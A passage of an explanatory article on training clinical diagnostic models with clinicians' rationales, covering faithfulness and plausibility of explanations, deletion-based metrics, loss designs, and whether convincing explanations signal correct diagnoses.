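# Training diagnostic models on clinicians' rationales, and whether good explanations mean correct diagnoses

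## What a clinical rationale is and what it is supposed to do

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes a patient's document or image and outputs a diagnosis, usually with a probability. Developers normally train such a model on thousands of cases, each labeled with only the correct diagnosis. Some developers also include the reason why the diagnosis is correct, either as a phrase that a clinician highlighted, a written justification, or a region marked on a scan. This reason is called a rationale, and training on rationales as well as labels is called rationale supervision. Researchers who pay for rationales want more accurate models, explanations that help clinicians catch a model's mistakes, or often both.

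In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman who had breast cancer eleven years ago now has a mass in the upper lobe of her right lung. The thoracic surgery clinic sends a needle biopsy to the laboratory, and the pathologist writes: "Adenocarcinoma. Tumour cells positive for TTF-1 and napsin A, negative for GATA3." The tumour may be a new lung cancer or a late spread from the breast, and the model's task is to name the organ where the cancer began. The correct label is *lung*.

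An extractive rationale for that label consists of words copied from the report, here "positive for TTF-1 and napsin A". A free-text rationale consists of new sentences: "The cells carry two proteins typical of lung adenocarcinoma and lack GATA3, which most breast cancers produce, so this is a new lung cancer and not a metastasis." For the CT scan that led to the biopsy, the rationale would be a marked region, an outline that a radiologist draws around the mass. The extractive rationale identifies the evidence but leaves the inference to the reader. The free-text rationale states the inference and the alternative it rules out, so it contains more claims that could be false. The outline shows where to look but doesn't explain what matters about that region.

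### Who supplies the reasons, and at what price

Rationales are often by-products of other work, and their origin affects what a model can learn from them. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, used 99,125 highlights from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. The highlights average 13.6 words, about 4% of a report. Certified tumor registrars, who code cancer cases for public statistics, had assigned the labels, but the highlights came from quality control. Data oncology specialists reviewed about a tenth of the reports that software had coded. When a specialist disagreed with the software's first choice, she entered the right cancer site and highlighted the words that supported it. The collection therefore leans towards reports that the software got wrong, a sampling bias that Metzner and colleagues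 list among their limitations.

Triage nurses, who sort arriving emergency patients by urgency, record far less of their reasoning. They follow structured protocols rather than diagnostic reasoning, according to *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language technology in emergency departments. The Boston emergency records used in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) contain vital signs, a pain score, a free-text chief complaint and the nurse's urgency level from 1 to 5. None of these fields records why the nurse chose that level, so anyone who wants a rationale has to extract it from the complaint or have someone write one afterwards.

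Doctors who publish case reports write out their reasoning. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a benchmark, MedR-Bench, that takes its reference reasoning for 1,453 cases from such reports. But these doctors write after they know how the case ended. This makes their reasoning a label-conditioned rationale, a justification by someone who knew the answer, and it may be much more direct than the thinking that led to the diagnosis. Radiologists' outlines can also be label-conditioned, if the radiologist draws them after seeing the biopsy result.

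Annotators take longer when they give reasons as well as labels. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, timed four people who classified film reviews as positive or negative. Three of them took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to classify a review and highlight the reasons as to classify it alone. The fourth took four and a half times as long. The extra time is fairly small for most people because they have to find reasons to classify a document anyway, so they only have to mark them. Adding highlights to documents that already have labels means reading them again, and all four annotators were quicker when they did both jobs at once. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of datasets with human rationales, cite other work in which the extra effort was small for some tasks.

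Medical documents are longer than film reviews, and the annotators are more expensive. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026), medical professionals marked 5,391 passages in 150 hospital discharge summaries, about 36 per summary, which was all the budget allowed. A fair test of rationales therefore has to compare them with the additional labelled cases that the same money would have bought, as Metzner and colleagues did in their cancer-registry experiment.

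### Teaching the model and checking the model

The argument for training on rationales rests on what machine-learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. The label *lung* applies to the whole pathology report and does not identify the stain results as the reason for the diagnosis. The words "thoracic surgery" accompany lung cancer almost as regularly as TTF-1 does, so a model trained only on labels needs many reports to separate the two, and it may never do so if they nearly always occur together. A clinician can identify the stain results as the reason by highlighting them in a single report.

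Zaidan and colleagues tested this idea on those film reviews. They made copies of each training review with a highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less confident in its verdict on the copy than on the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and it reached 91.7% when only half of the reviews had highlights. The classifier was a simple one based on which words occurred in a review, and one of the researchers made all the highlights, so the experiment was very different from training a modern language model on hospital records. It does show that reasons can teach a classifier something that labels leave out. But they can't replace the full text, since a classifier trained on the highlighted phrases alone did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed.

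The other hope is that rationales will help clinicians check a model's output. A clinician who sees only "*lung*, 0.90" can accept it or work through the case herself, but if she also sees "positive for TTF-1 and napsin A", she can check those few words against her own knowledge. This helps only if wrong diagnoses tend to come with visibly bad reasons, and the film reviews give a small reason for doubt. In four instances, one annotator highlighted a phrase as support for a positive verdict while another highlighted part of the same phrase as support for an incorrect negative verdict. One of the phrases began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", so both annotators could point to real words in the review.

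Teaching a model with rationales and giving clinicians explanations to check are separate goals, and a model can meet one without the other. Metzner and colleagues trained models on highlights, but the models output only a cancer site, so clinicians had no explanation to check. A developer can also train a model on labels alone and add a second component that writes explanations, in which case the explanations taught the model nothing. In a study by Li and colleagues, explanations improved while accuracy fell. The task was to assign ICD codes, the standard diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. They trained one model to mark phrases and attach a code to each, using rationales that a language model had generated. Compared with a standard coding model, its score for exact agreement with experts' highlights was higher (26.5 versus 4.1 out of 100), but its macro F1, an accuracy measure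 that counts rare codes as much as common ones, was lower (53.5 versus 61.1). F1 pooled across all code assignments was nearly the same (67.8 versus 68.2), which suggests that most of the loss was in the less common codes.

### Convincing, true, and actually used

"Better-looking" is ambiguous, because people judge explanations by at least three standards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two of them in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. In medicine, a third standard is explanation correctness, which is whether the statements in the explanation are true of the patient and of medicine. The case of the woman with the lung mass can illustrate how an explanation might meet one standard but fail another.

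1. The model outputs *lung* because of the stain results and displays "positive for TTF-1 and napsin A". The explanation is convincing, true and faithful.
2. The model outputs *lung* because the specimen came from the thoracic surgery clinic, a cue that worked for most of its training reports. It displays the same stain results. The pathologist is convinced, every word is true, the diagnosis is right, and the explanation played no part in the decision. When the clinic sends a biopsy from a patient whose breast cancer really has spread, the model will probably output *lung* again.
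3. The model uses the clinic as its cue and displays "thoracic surgery clinic". This is faithful and true, and no pathologist would accept it as a reason. The poor explanation is a useful one here, since it exposes the shortcut.
4. The model processes "negative for GATA3" as if the stain were positive, outputs *breast*, and writes that GATA3 and the patient's history indicate a metastasis. The explanation may be perfectly faithful. It would also persuade any reader who did not go back to the report, and it is false.

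A pathologist cannot tell whether the stain explanation is honest or hides the clinic shortcut, because the wording is the same in both cases. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should have no place in a test of faithfulness. If people already understood how the model arrived at its output, they would not need the explanation. Similarly, DeYoung and colleagues point out that agreement between a model's highlights and an expert's does not establish that the model relied on the highlighted words. Jiang and colleagues apply the argument to scoring sheets for clinical reasoning, which can be used to check what a model's answer states but not why the model stated it. They conclude that testing faithfulness requires an intervention, in which the input or the reasoning is changed and the effect on the output is observed.

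Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model is correct.

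An unfaithful explanation can still help users spot errors. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides, yet users who trust the nicer-looking ones will make better decisions. This requires only a correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right. So whether a good explanation signals a correct diagnosis is an empirical question, and evidence about faithfulness alone cannot settle it. But the correlation may hold in the hospital where someone measured it and vanish in the next one, whereas a faithful explanation would at least show the clinic name when the model relies on it.

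### Measuring faithfulness by deleting words

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree rather than treated as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ. Two measures of degree have become standard for extractive rationales, and both involve deleting words and running the model again. DeYoung and colleagues included them in their benchmark, and Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Metzner and colleagues use the rescaled versions.

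Let $x$ be the full report and $\hat{y}$ the diagnosis that the model ranks first. Let $\alpha$ be a mask that keeps the words of the rationale and drops the rest, so that $1-\alpha$ keeps everything except the rationale. *Sufficiency* measures whether the rationale alone reproduces the prediction:

$$\mathrm{Suff}(x,\hat{y},\alpha) = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x,\alpha)\big)$$

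*Comprehensiveness* measures whether removing the rationale lowers the prediction:

$$\mathrm{Comp}(x,\hat{y},\alpha) = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x,1-\alpha)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives *lung* a probability of 0.90 on the full report, 0.70 on the words "positive for TTF-1 and napsin A" alone, and 0.40 on the report without those words. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. A faithful rationale should score high on both. If the model had relied on the name of the clinic, deleting the stain results would have left the probability near 0.90 and comprehensiveness near zero, which is how the measure can catch an explanation that no reader could fault. (Some papers turn the sufficiency scale round. Li and colleagues report the drop itself, measured in coding performance, so that lower is better.)

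Both formulas use $\hat{y}$, the model's own first choice, instead of the correct diagnosis, so a highlight for a wrong answer can score as well as one for a right answer.

The scores also depend heavily on the model. Suppose the model assigned *lung* a probability of 0.70 on a blank page, because lung cancers dominated its training data. The stain results would still have a sufficiency of 0.80 while adding nothing. Carton and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the sufficiency of an empty rationale and dividing by one minus that sufficiency. A blank page at 0.70 has a sufficiency of 0.80, so the corrected score is (0.80 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0. A blank page at 0.30 has a sufficiency of 0.40, so the corrected score is (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.67. In a related effect, cancer sites with more training reports had highlights with higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness,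 which Metzner and colleagues attributed to the model's growing confidence rather than to better or worse highlighting.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. Carton and colleagues applied both measures to rationales that people had marked in six general datasets, and these often scored poorly. In one comment that contained two insults, the annotator highlighted only one. Comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the model could still classify the comment from the other insult. A pathology report that gives the stain results in one paragraph and "consistent with lung primary" in another would produce the same result. In a different example, the annotator left out the title of the album being discussed, which any human reader would have understood from context, and sufficiency fell to 0.005. On five of the six datasets, human rationales had lower sufficiency with the study's most accurate model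 than with simpler models. A low score on an expert's highlight may therefore reflect a gap in the highlight, repetition in the document or a property of the model.

High scores can be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a procedure that detects whether the input is a whole document or one with words deleted, and adjusts the output to match. On a dataset of clinical-trial articles, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65 while the model's F1 score stayed at 58.2. Few developers of diagnostic models would do this on purpose, but even without manipulation, a model's output on a report with words deleted may not reveal much about how it handles the intact report. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, still describes validating faithfulness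 measures as an open problem. Free-text rationales are even harder to test, because they consist of new sentences rather than passages a researcher could delete from the patient's report.

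## How rationales enter training, and what theory predicts

Developers who have collected rationales still have to choose where in training to use them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower a quantity called the loss. With labels alone, the loss for one patient is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\log p(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the patient's report, $y$ is the correct diagnosis and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. For the woman with the lung mass, the loss is 0.11 if the model gives *lung* a probability of 0.90, and 2.30 if it gives 0.10. Most ways of using rationales either supply more cases for this loss or add a second term to it.

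### Highlights as examples, as word labels and as penalties

The simplest method keeps the loss and enlarges the training set. Metzner and colleagues entered each highlight as a separate case, with the label of the report it came from, so that "positive for TTF-1 and napsin A" became a very short report labelled *lung*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}-\log p(y_i\mid x_i) \;+\; \sum_{j}-\log p(y_j\mid r_j)$$

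Here $r_j$ is a highlight, which is meant to serve as a report with the noise removed and so give the model a direct link between evidence and cancer site. The method needs no change to the model, but just over half of the training cases become fragments of about 14 words, while the reports the model receives in use are nearly 600 words long. A model can learn what the stain results mean without getting any better at finding them in a long report. Zaidan and colleagues' film-review classifier avoided this problem by comparing each full review with a copy that lacked the highlight, so it always worked on documents of roughly normal length.

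Another option is to label every word. Let $m_j$ be 1 if the annotator highlighted word $j$ and 0 if not, and let $q_j$ be the model's probability that word $j$ belongs to the rationale. For a report of $n$ words, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y\mid x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[m_j\log q_j + (1-m_j)\log(1-q_j)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the word labels count. This is much more detailed feedback than one label per report, but it has two weaknesses. Highlights cover only about 4% of a cancer report, so a model that marks nothing is right about 96% of the words. And the formula treats every unmarked word as irrelevant. If the pathologist wrote "consistent with lung primary" further down and the annotator saw no need to mark it, training pushes the model to disregard a perfectly good piece of evidence.

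Developers can also use the highlights to steer attention, the weights with which a text model combines information from different words. If $a_j$ is the weight on word $j$, a typical penalty is $\lambda\sum_j(1-m_j)\,a_j$, which grows as attention falls outside the highlight. Li, Ma and Peng (2024) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that the prediction also depends on the content these weights multiply. A model could therefore satisfy the penalty and still depend on the name of the clinic. In preliminary tests by Metzner and colleagues, word labels and attention masks both performed worse than highlights used as extra examples, so their main experiment used extra examples.

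Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the penalty on the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if one input changed slightly. An expert marks the inputs that should not matter. For case $n$ and input $d$, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{k}-y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small parameters}}$$

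where $k$ runs over the possible diagnoses, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct one, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the model's probability and $\theta_i$ are the parameters. The first term is the ordinary label loss and the third is a standard guard against overfitting. The middle term is zero only if small changes to the marked inputs leave the output alone. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging them on relevant ones because nobody knows how large a relevant gradient should be. In a clear-cut case it should be small, since no slight change would alter the diagnosis.

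The researchers tested the penalty on handwritten digits. Each training image had a small grey square in one corner whose shade indicated the digit, but in the test images the shade was random. Without the penalty, the network classified 55% of the test digits correctly, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

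Developers usually tune settings like $\lambda_1$ on held-out cases, but these tend to contain the same shortcut as the training cases, so a model scores better by using it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal in size. They also concede that gradients are hard to interpret, and marks hard to specify, when individual inputs mean nothing to a person. This is true of most text models, because they convert words into long lists of numbers.

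The penalty is soft because experts' marks may be imprecise. Li, Ma and Peng state the ideal for images as a hard constraint. The model should minimise its prediction error subject to $g(x,r;f)=V(x,r)$, where $g$ gives the pixels that model $f$ uses for reason $r$ in image $x$, and $V$ gives the pixels where the evidence for $r$ actually lies. They call a prediction "double-correct" when both the prediction and the evidence used for it are correct. Since $V$ would require someone to outline the evidence for every reason in every image, they replace the constraint with approximations that need no outlines. Medical imaging groups sometimes have such outlines, or recordings of where radiologists looked.

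### Writing the reason before or after the diagnosis

A developer can't turn a free-text rationale into a mask over the report, so the usual approach is to train the model to write it. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the loss for a text is the sum of $-\log p$ over its tokens. The model now has to produce both a rationale $r$ and a label $y$, and there are two ways to split their joint probability:

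$$\text{rationale-first:}\quad p(r,y\mid x) = p(r\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,r)$$

$$\text{label-first:}\quad p(r,y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)\;p(r\mid x,y)$$

The two orderings are equivalent as statements about probability, but trained models differ in use because they write a single text from left to right. A rationale-first model writes one rationale and then chooses a label that depends on it. Computing its overall probability of a label, $p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)$, would require averaging over all the rationales it might have written. A label-first model gives $p(y\mid x)$ directly, and the hospital can stop generation after the label if nobody needs the explanation.

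When the label comes before the rationale, training on the rationale can improve the label only through the shared parameters. To predict the words "TTF-1" and "napsin A" in the rationale, the model has to pick up the stain results while it processes the report, and it uses the same processing to predict the label.

Both orders run into a problem of proportion. Suppose that the rationale is 120 tokens long and the label is one token. If the developer averages the loss over all tokens,

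$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{121}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{120}-\log p(r_t\mid\cdot)\;-\;\log p(y\mid\cdot)\Big)$$

then the label has a weight of 1/121, or 0.83%. The other 99% goes to wording, including phrases such as "in keeping with" that have no bearing on the diagnosis. The exact share of the loss varies with how hard each token is to predict, but a developer who does nothing about it is mostly training a writer of rationales.

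Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, dealt with this by weighting the two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and crowd workers had written an explanation for each pair. The researchers tried nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy. The resulting label-first network was about as accurate as one trained on labels alone (83.96% versus 84.01%). In 80 test pairs that it had labelled correctly, the researchers judged only about 35% of its explanations correct. When they trained a similar network only to write explanations, about 50% were correct, but a second network that had to choose the label from those explanations was right only 81.59% of the time.

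### Two tasks with a weight between them

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, separated the tasks completely. Each training case appears twice, once with the prefix "[label]", to which the model should respond with the answer, and once with the prefix "[rationale]", to which it should respond with the reasons. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

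The rationales came from PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and the model being trained had 220 million. Hsieh and colleagues used the same rationales to compare training on separate tasks with joint training, in which the model writes the rationale and then the label as one text. On ANLI, a hard set of sentence pairs, accuracy was 43.58% with labels alone, 43.50% with joint training and 49.58% with separate tasks. On commonsense questions it was 62.19%, 61.37% and 63.29%. Joint training was slightly less accurate than training on labels alone on these two datasets, while separate tasks were more accurate than labels alone on all four datasets tested. None of the datasets was medical.

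When the answer and the explanation are separate tasks, nothing ties one to the other. The model learns $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(r\mid x)$, and neither is conditioned on the other's output. It can answer *breast* under one prefix and explain under the other why the tumour came from the lung. *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from telephone triage, in which such a model wrote that an infant's gasping required immediate evaluation but recommended a doctor's visit within 24 hours. The contradiction is a fault in the model, but it lets the nurse see that something is wrong.

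In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested how much a rationale's reasoning matters when the rationale comes after the label or in a separate task. They asked a language model to justify the correct answers to three sets of commonsense questions, then trained smaller models on the justifications. In some runs, they shuffled the words of each justification before training. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-2, the oldest of the three smaller models.

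| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

Shuffling badly hurt the rationale-first models but made almost no difference to the label-first ones. A short list of the most influential words from each rationale worked about as well as the whole text. Label-first training may therefore help more by highlighting a few words that connect the question to the answer than by teaching the model to reason. So a gain in diagnostic accuracy from free-text rationales is no evidence that the model has learned the clinical argument in them.

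The two studies disagree about rationale-first training. On CommonsenseQA, which both used, it lowered accuracy slightly in Hsieh and colleagues' study and raised it by four points in Wadhwa and colleagues' study. The studies used different models to write the rationales and different models to learn from them, so it is hard to say why the results differ. In both, training with rationales worked better when the model did not have to write one before answering.

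### Reasons written for an answer already known

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, use "explanation" for the data one might collect by asking a person, "Why does data point x have label y?" The answer is a label-conditioned rationale, which Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, write as $R(x,y)$, where $x$ is the record and $y$ the correct label. Rationale-first training then uses the sequence

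$$x \;\rightarrow\; R(x,y) \;\rightarrow\; y$$

During training, the label comes after a rationale that someone wrote for the right answer, but when the model is in use, the right answer is unknown and the label comes after whatever rationale the model has just generated.

This matters because label-conditioned rationales tend to reveal the label. A model needs hardly any medical knowledge to write *lung* after "so this is a new lung cancer and not a metastasis". If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, the label loss is 0.02, compared with 0.69 if it gave two diagnoses equal probability. With a loss this small and under 1% of the weight, the label contributes very little to training, and the final step mostly teaches the model to copy a conclusion from the rationale.

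Camburu and colleagues measured both sides of this gap. A network given only the human explanations, without the sentence pairs, predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. With explanations generated by a trained model, accuracy was at best 81.71%, slightly below the 84.01% of a network that predicted the label directly from the sentences. A language model that writes its rationale before the label still has the patient's record as input, so it could in principle predict the correct label despite a bad rationale. Its training includes few examples of this, because the rationales it is trained on are always right.

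An invented example shows how tightly this can cap accuracy. A model must decide between two diagnoses. Its rationale favours the right one in 75% of patients, and its label agrees with its rationale 98% of the time. Accuracy is

$$0.75\times0.98 + 0.25\times0.02 = 0.74$$

A direct classifier trained on the same records might reach 85% accuracy, while the rationale-first model would stay at 74%. Even if its label always matched its rationale, it would reach only 75%. The model effectively settles the diagnosis while writing the rationale, a step that training has optimised mainly for wording. If it gives a probability of 0.98 to whichever diagnosis its rationale favours, nearly all of the quarter of patients who get a wrong rationale will also get a wrong diagnosis, stated with high confidence.

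Many systems pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, which can also lower accuracy. Suppose, in another invented example, that the evidence makes *lung* 80% likely for a certain kind of patient, and the model has learned this exactly. A direct classifier answers *lung* every time and is right for 80% of these patients. A model that randomly starts 80% of its rationales in favour of *lung* and 20% in favour of *breast*, then gives the diagnosis each rationale favours, is right for $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$. Writing many rationales and taking a vote would recover most of the loss, but would take many times the computation.

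Label-first training removes this problem for the diagnosis but moves it to the explanation. The model learns to explain correct labels, but in use it must explain its own predictions, some of which are wrong. Hasan and colleagues try to prepare it for this by gradually replacing the correct label with the model's prediction during training. Even when the prediction is wrong, though, the target is still the rationale for the correct label.

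Reinforcement learning deals with the mismatch more directly, because the model trains on rationales that it wrote itself. It produces a rationale and a label for a training patient, a scoring rule turns them into a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A simple version maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{(r,y)\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}(y=y^*) + \beta\,q(x,r)\big]$$

where $y^*$ is the correct diagnosis, the first term is 1 when the model gets it right and 0 when it doesn't, and $q$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning. A clinician, a scoring sheet or another model can supply $q$. If $\beta$ is zero, training reinforces any text that precedes a correct label, including a rationale that cites the clinic. If $\beta$ is large, good writing can outweigh a wrong diagnosis. With $\beta=2$, a persuasive rationale for the wrong cancer site ($q=0.9$) earns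 1.8, and a clumsy one for the right site ($q=0.2$) earns 1.4. Paying for quality only when the diagnosis is correct avoids that particular failure. It still leaves the question of what $q$ measures, and a scorer who reads only the text is scoring plausibility.

### Why marked evidence should help

The argument for a gain in accuracy is that rationales rule out shortcuts. Learning theory has a simple version of it. Suppose that a model chooses from a finite list $H$ of possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all the training cases. To have an error rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

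$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

training cases. If 5,000 words might each be the sign of lung cancer, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, about 230 cases suffice. If highlights cut the candidates to 50, about 140 do. Neural networks do not choose from short lists, so the formula shows the direction of the effect and not much about its size.

The saving was far larger in a toy experiment by Ross and colleagues. A network could classify their tiny coloured images by either of two rules: the four corners had the same colour, or three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Trained on labels alone, the network needed almost 10,000 images to reach 95% accuracy. With a penalty on every pixel except the corners, it needed fewer than 100. The marks showing which pixels mattered were complete and free of error, and the corner rule was easy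 to learn. When the researchers penalised the corners instead, they ruled out a valid rule, and accuracy fell unless the training set was large enough for the network to learn the top-row rule. An annotator who marks only part of the evidence could lower a diagnostic model's accuracy in the same way.

Marks may help more by directing the model to the stain results instead of the clinic's name, when the two always occur together, than by reducing the number of cases it needs. A test at the same hospital wouldn't reveal this improvement, because the clinic's name works as well as the stains there, and a model that has lost a useful shortcut may even score lower. The gain should appear when the model moves to a hospital with a different referral pattern, so an experiment that trains and tests on records from one source can miss the effect that the theory most clearly predicts.

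Marks also leave some shortcuts in place. Ross and colleagues describe a model for pneumonia patients in which asthma lowered the predicted risk, because hospitals had given patients with asthma better care. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. A doctor asked to mark the relevant parts of the record would surely mark asthma, so penalizing the model for using anything else would not correct the error. The doctor could explain that asthma raises the risk only in a free-text rationale.

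Researchers hope that free-text explanations are harder to fake than labels. Camburu and colleagues showed a network only the second sentence of each pair, although the task requires both. It still got 66 of 100 labels right from telltale words, but another network given the same input wrote only about 7 correct explanations per 100. So a model that writes correct explanations must have used the actual evidence somewhere, but not necessarily for its label. In label-first training or with separate tasks, the label can still depend on telltale words while the explanation draws on the rest of the text.

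### Why convincing reasons could hurt

A clinician who explains a known outcome looks for findings that fit it. Su and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the problems in their dementia experiment, because the risk factors in a convincing explanation may also be common among people who never develop the disease.

Another invented example shows how large the distortion can be. High blood pressure is in the records of 600 of 1,000 people who later developed dementia and 500 of 1,000 who did not. It is weak evidence, since only 55% of the people with it developed dementia. Someone who knows the outcomes then writes a rationale for each person. She cites high blood pressure as a warning sign for 540 of the 600 who had it and developed dementia, but for only 50 of the 500 who had it and did not, because for them she is explaining why dementia did not develop. In the training text,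 92% of the people whose rationales cite high blood pressure go on to develop dementia.

A rationale-first model learns the 92% figure. In use it doesn't have the outcome, so it will tend to mention high blood pressure at similar rates in both groups, and that mention will then count as strong evidence. This would produce many false alarms among people with ordinary risk factors. Checking the training rationales for errors would not prevent this, because it could happen even if every sentence in them were medically accurate. Label-first training avoids this problem because the label doesn't depend on what the rationale mentions.

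The arguments for gain and harm therefore apply to different kinds of task. TTF-1 and napsin A separate lung cancer from breast cancer, so a rationale that cites them directs the model to the right evidence. Five-year dementia risk depends on many weak signs combined, and a short explanation can include only a few of them. In theory, rationales should work best where a few findings settle the diagnosis and labelled cases are scarce, and worst where the rationale comes before the diagnosis and its author had to choose among weak signs.

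### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

The remaining argument is more about the reader of the explanation than the accuracy of the model. The training set contains only rationales for each patient's correct label. It has no rationales for wrong labels marked as bad, and few in which the clinician admits the evidence is weak. A model trained on it may learn to take any label, right or wrong, and assemble the findings that support it. For example, the woman's record mentions breast cancer eleven years ago, so a model that had chosen *breast* could write a fluent paragraph about late recurrence.

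Li, Ma and Peng give an example from outside medicine. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images as input, described a truck's open cab door as closed. Its explanation, that the door lined up with the body of the cab and showed no gaps, was what a person would say about a door that really was closed.

Whether such explanations hide errors depends on how often experts find them convincing when the diagnosis is right and when it is wrong. Suppose that a model is right for 80% of patients and that experts find 90% of its explanations convincing when it is right. If they also find 90% convincing when it is wrong, the chance that the diagnosis is correct stays at 80% whether or not the explanation is convincing. If they find only 45% convincing when it is wrong, the chance rises to 89% after a convincing explanation and falls to 42% after an unconvincing one. This calculation requires ratings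 for both right and wrong diagnoses, which researchers do not always collect. Camburu and colleagues, for example, scored their label-first network's explanations only where the label was correct.

The masking argument rests on several premises that could turn out to be false:

1. *The model writes equally well for any label.* It may not. Wrong labels are rare in its training, and a label that doesn't fit the record could produce vaguer or more confused text. On the other hand, models probably make many of their mistakes on patients whose evidence really is mixed, and for those patients a good case for the wrong diagnosis already exists.
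2. *The record contains enough material for the wrong diagnosis.* Where it doesn't, the model has to invent a finding or misread one, as when it treats a negative GATA3 stain as positive. A reader who goes back to the report can catch that.
3. *The reader does not notice what the explanation leaves out.* An omission is harder to catch than a false statement. In one of Camburu and colleagues' examples, the network ignored the fact that the people in a scene were facing a camera, concluded that they might not be posing for a picture, and gave an explanation that was otherwise sound.
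4. *The explanation follows the label.* This is true by design in label-first training, and nearly true in rationale-first training if the last step copies the conclusion. With separate tasks the explanation may argue for the correct diagnosis while the label is wrong, and the contradiction is there for anyone to see.

If the fourth premise matters as much as it seems to, training the explanation and the label as separate tasks should produce the clearest warnings of error, though it also produces the most inconsistent output. Training that makes the explanation agree with the label would remove some of those warnings unless it also made the label more accurate.

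## Training experiments with rationales from clinicians

Rationales should help models find the organ where a cancer began, since a few findings in a pathology report are often enough to identify it. Metzner and colleagues had almost a hundred thousand highlights to train on. They also trained the same models on an equal number of extra labelled reports, so their results show how much highlights help compared with ordinary labels.

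### Highlights versus more reports

Their data were 128,649 pathology reports, each labelled with one of 69 cancer sites. They trained on 87,252 reports, each with at least one highlight, and tested on 22,012. Both models build on Clinical Longformer, a language model for medical text that can process documents of about 4,000 tokens. The base model adds an ordinary classifier, and the phrase-attention model also has a layer that weights phrases as well as single words.

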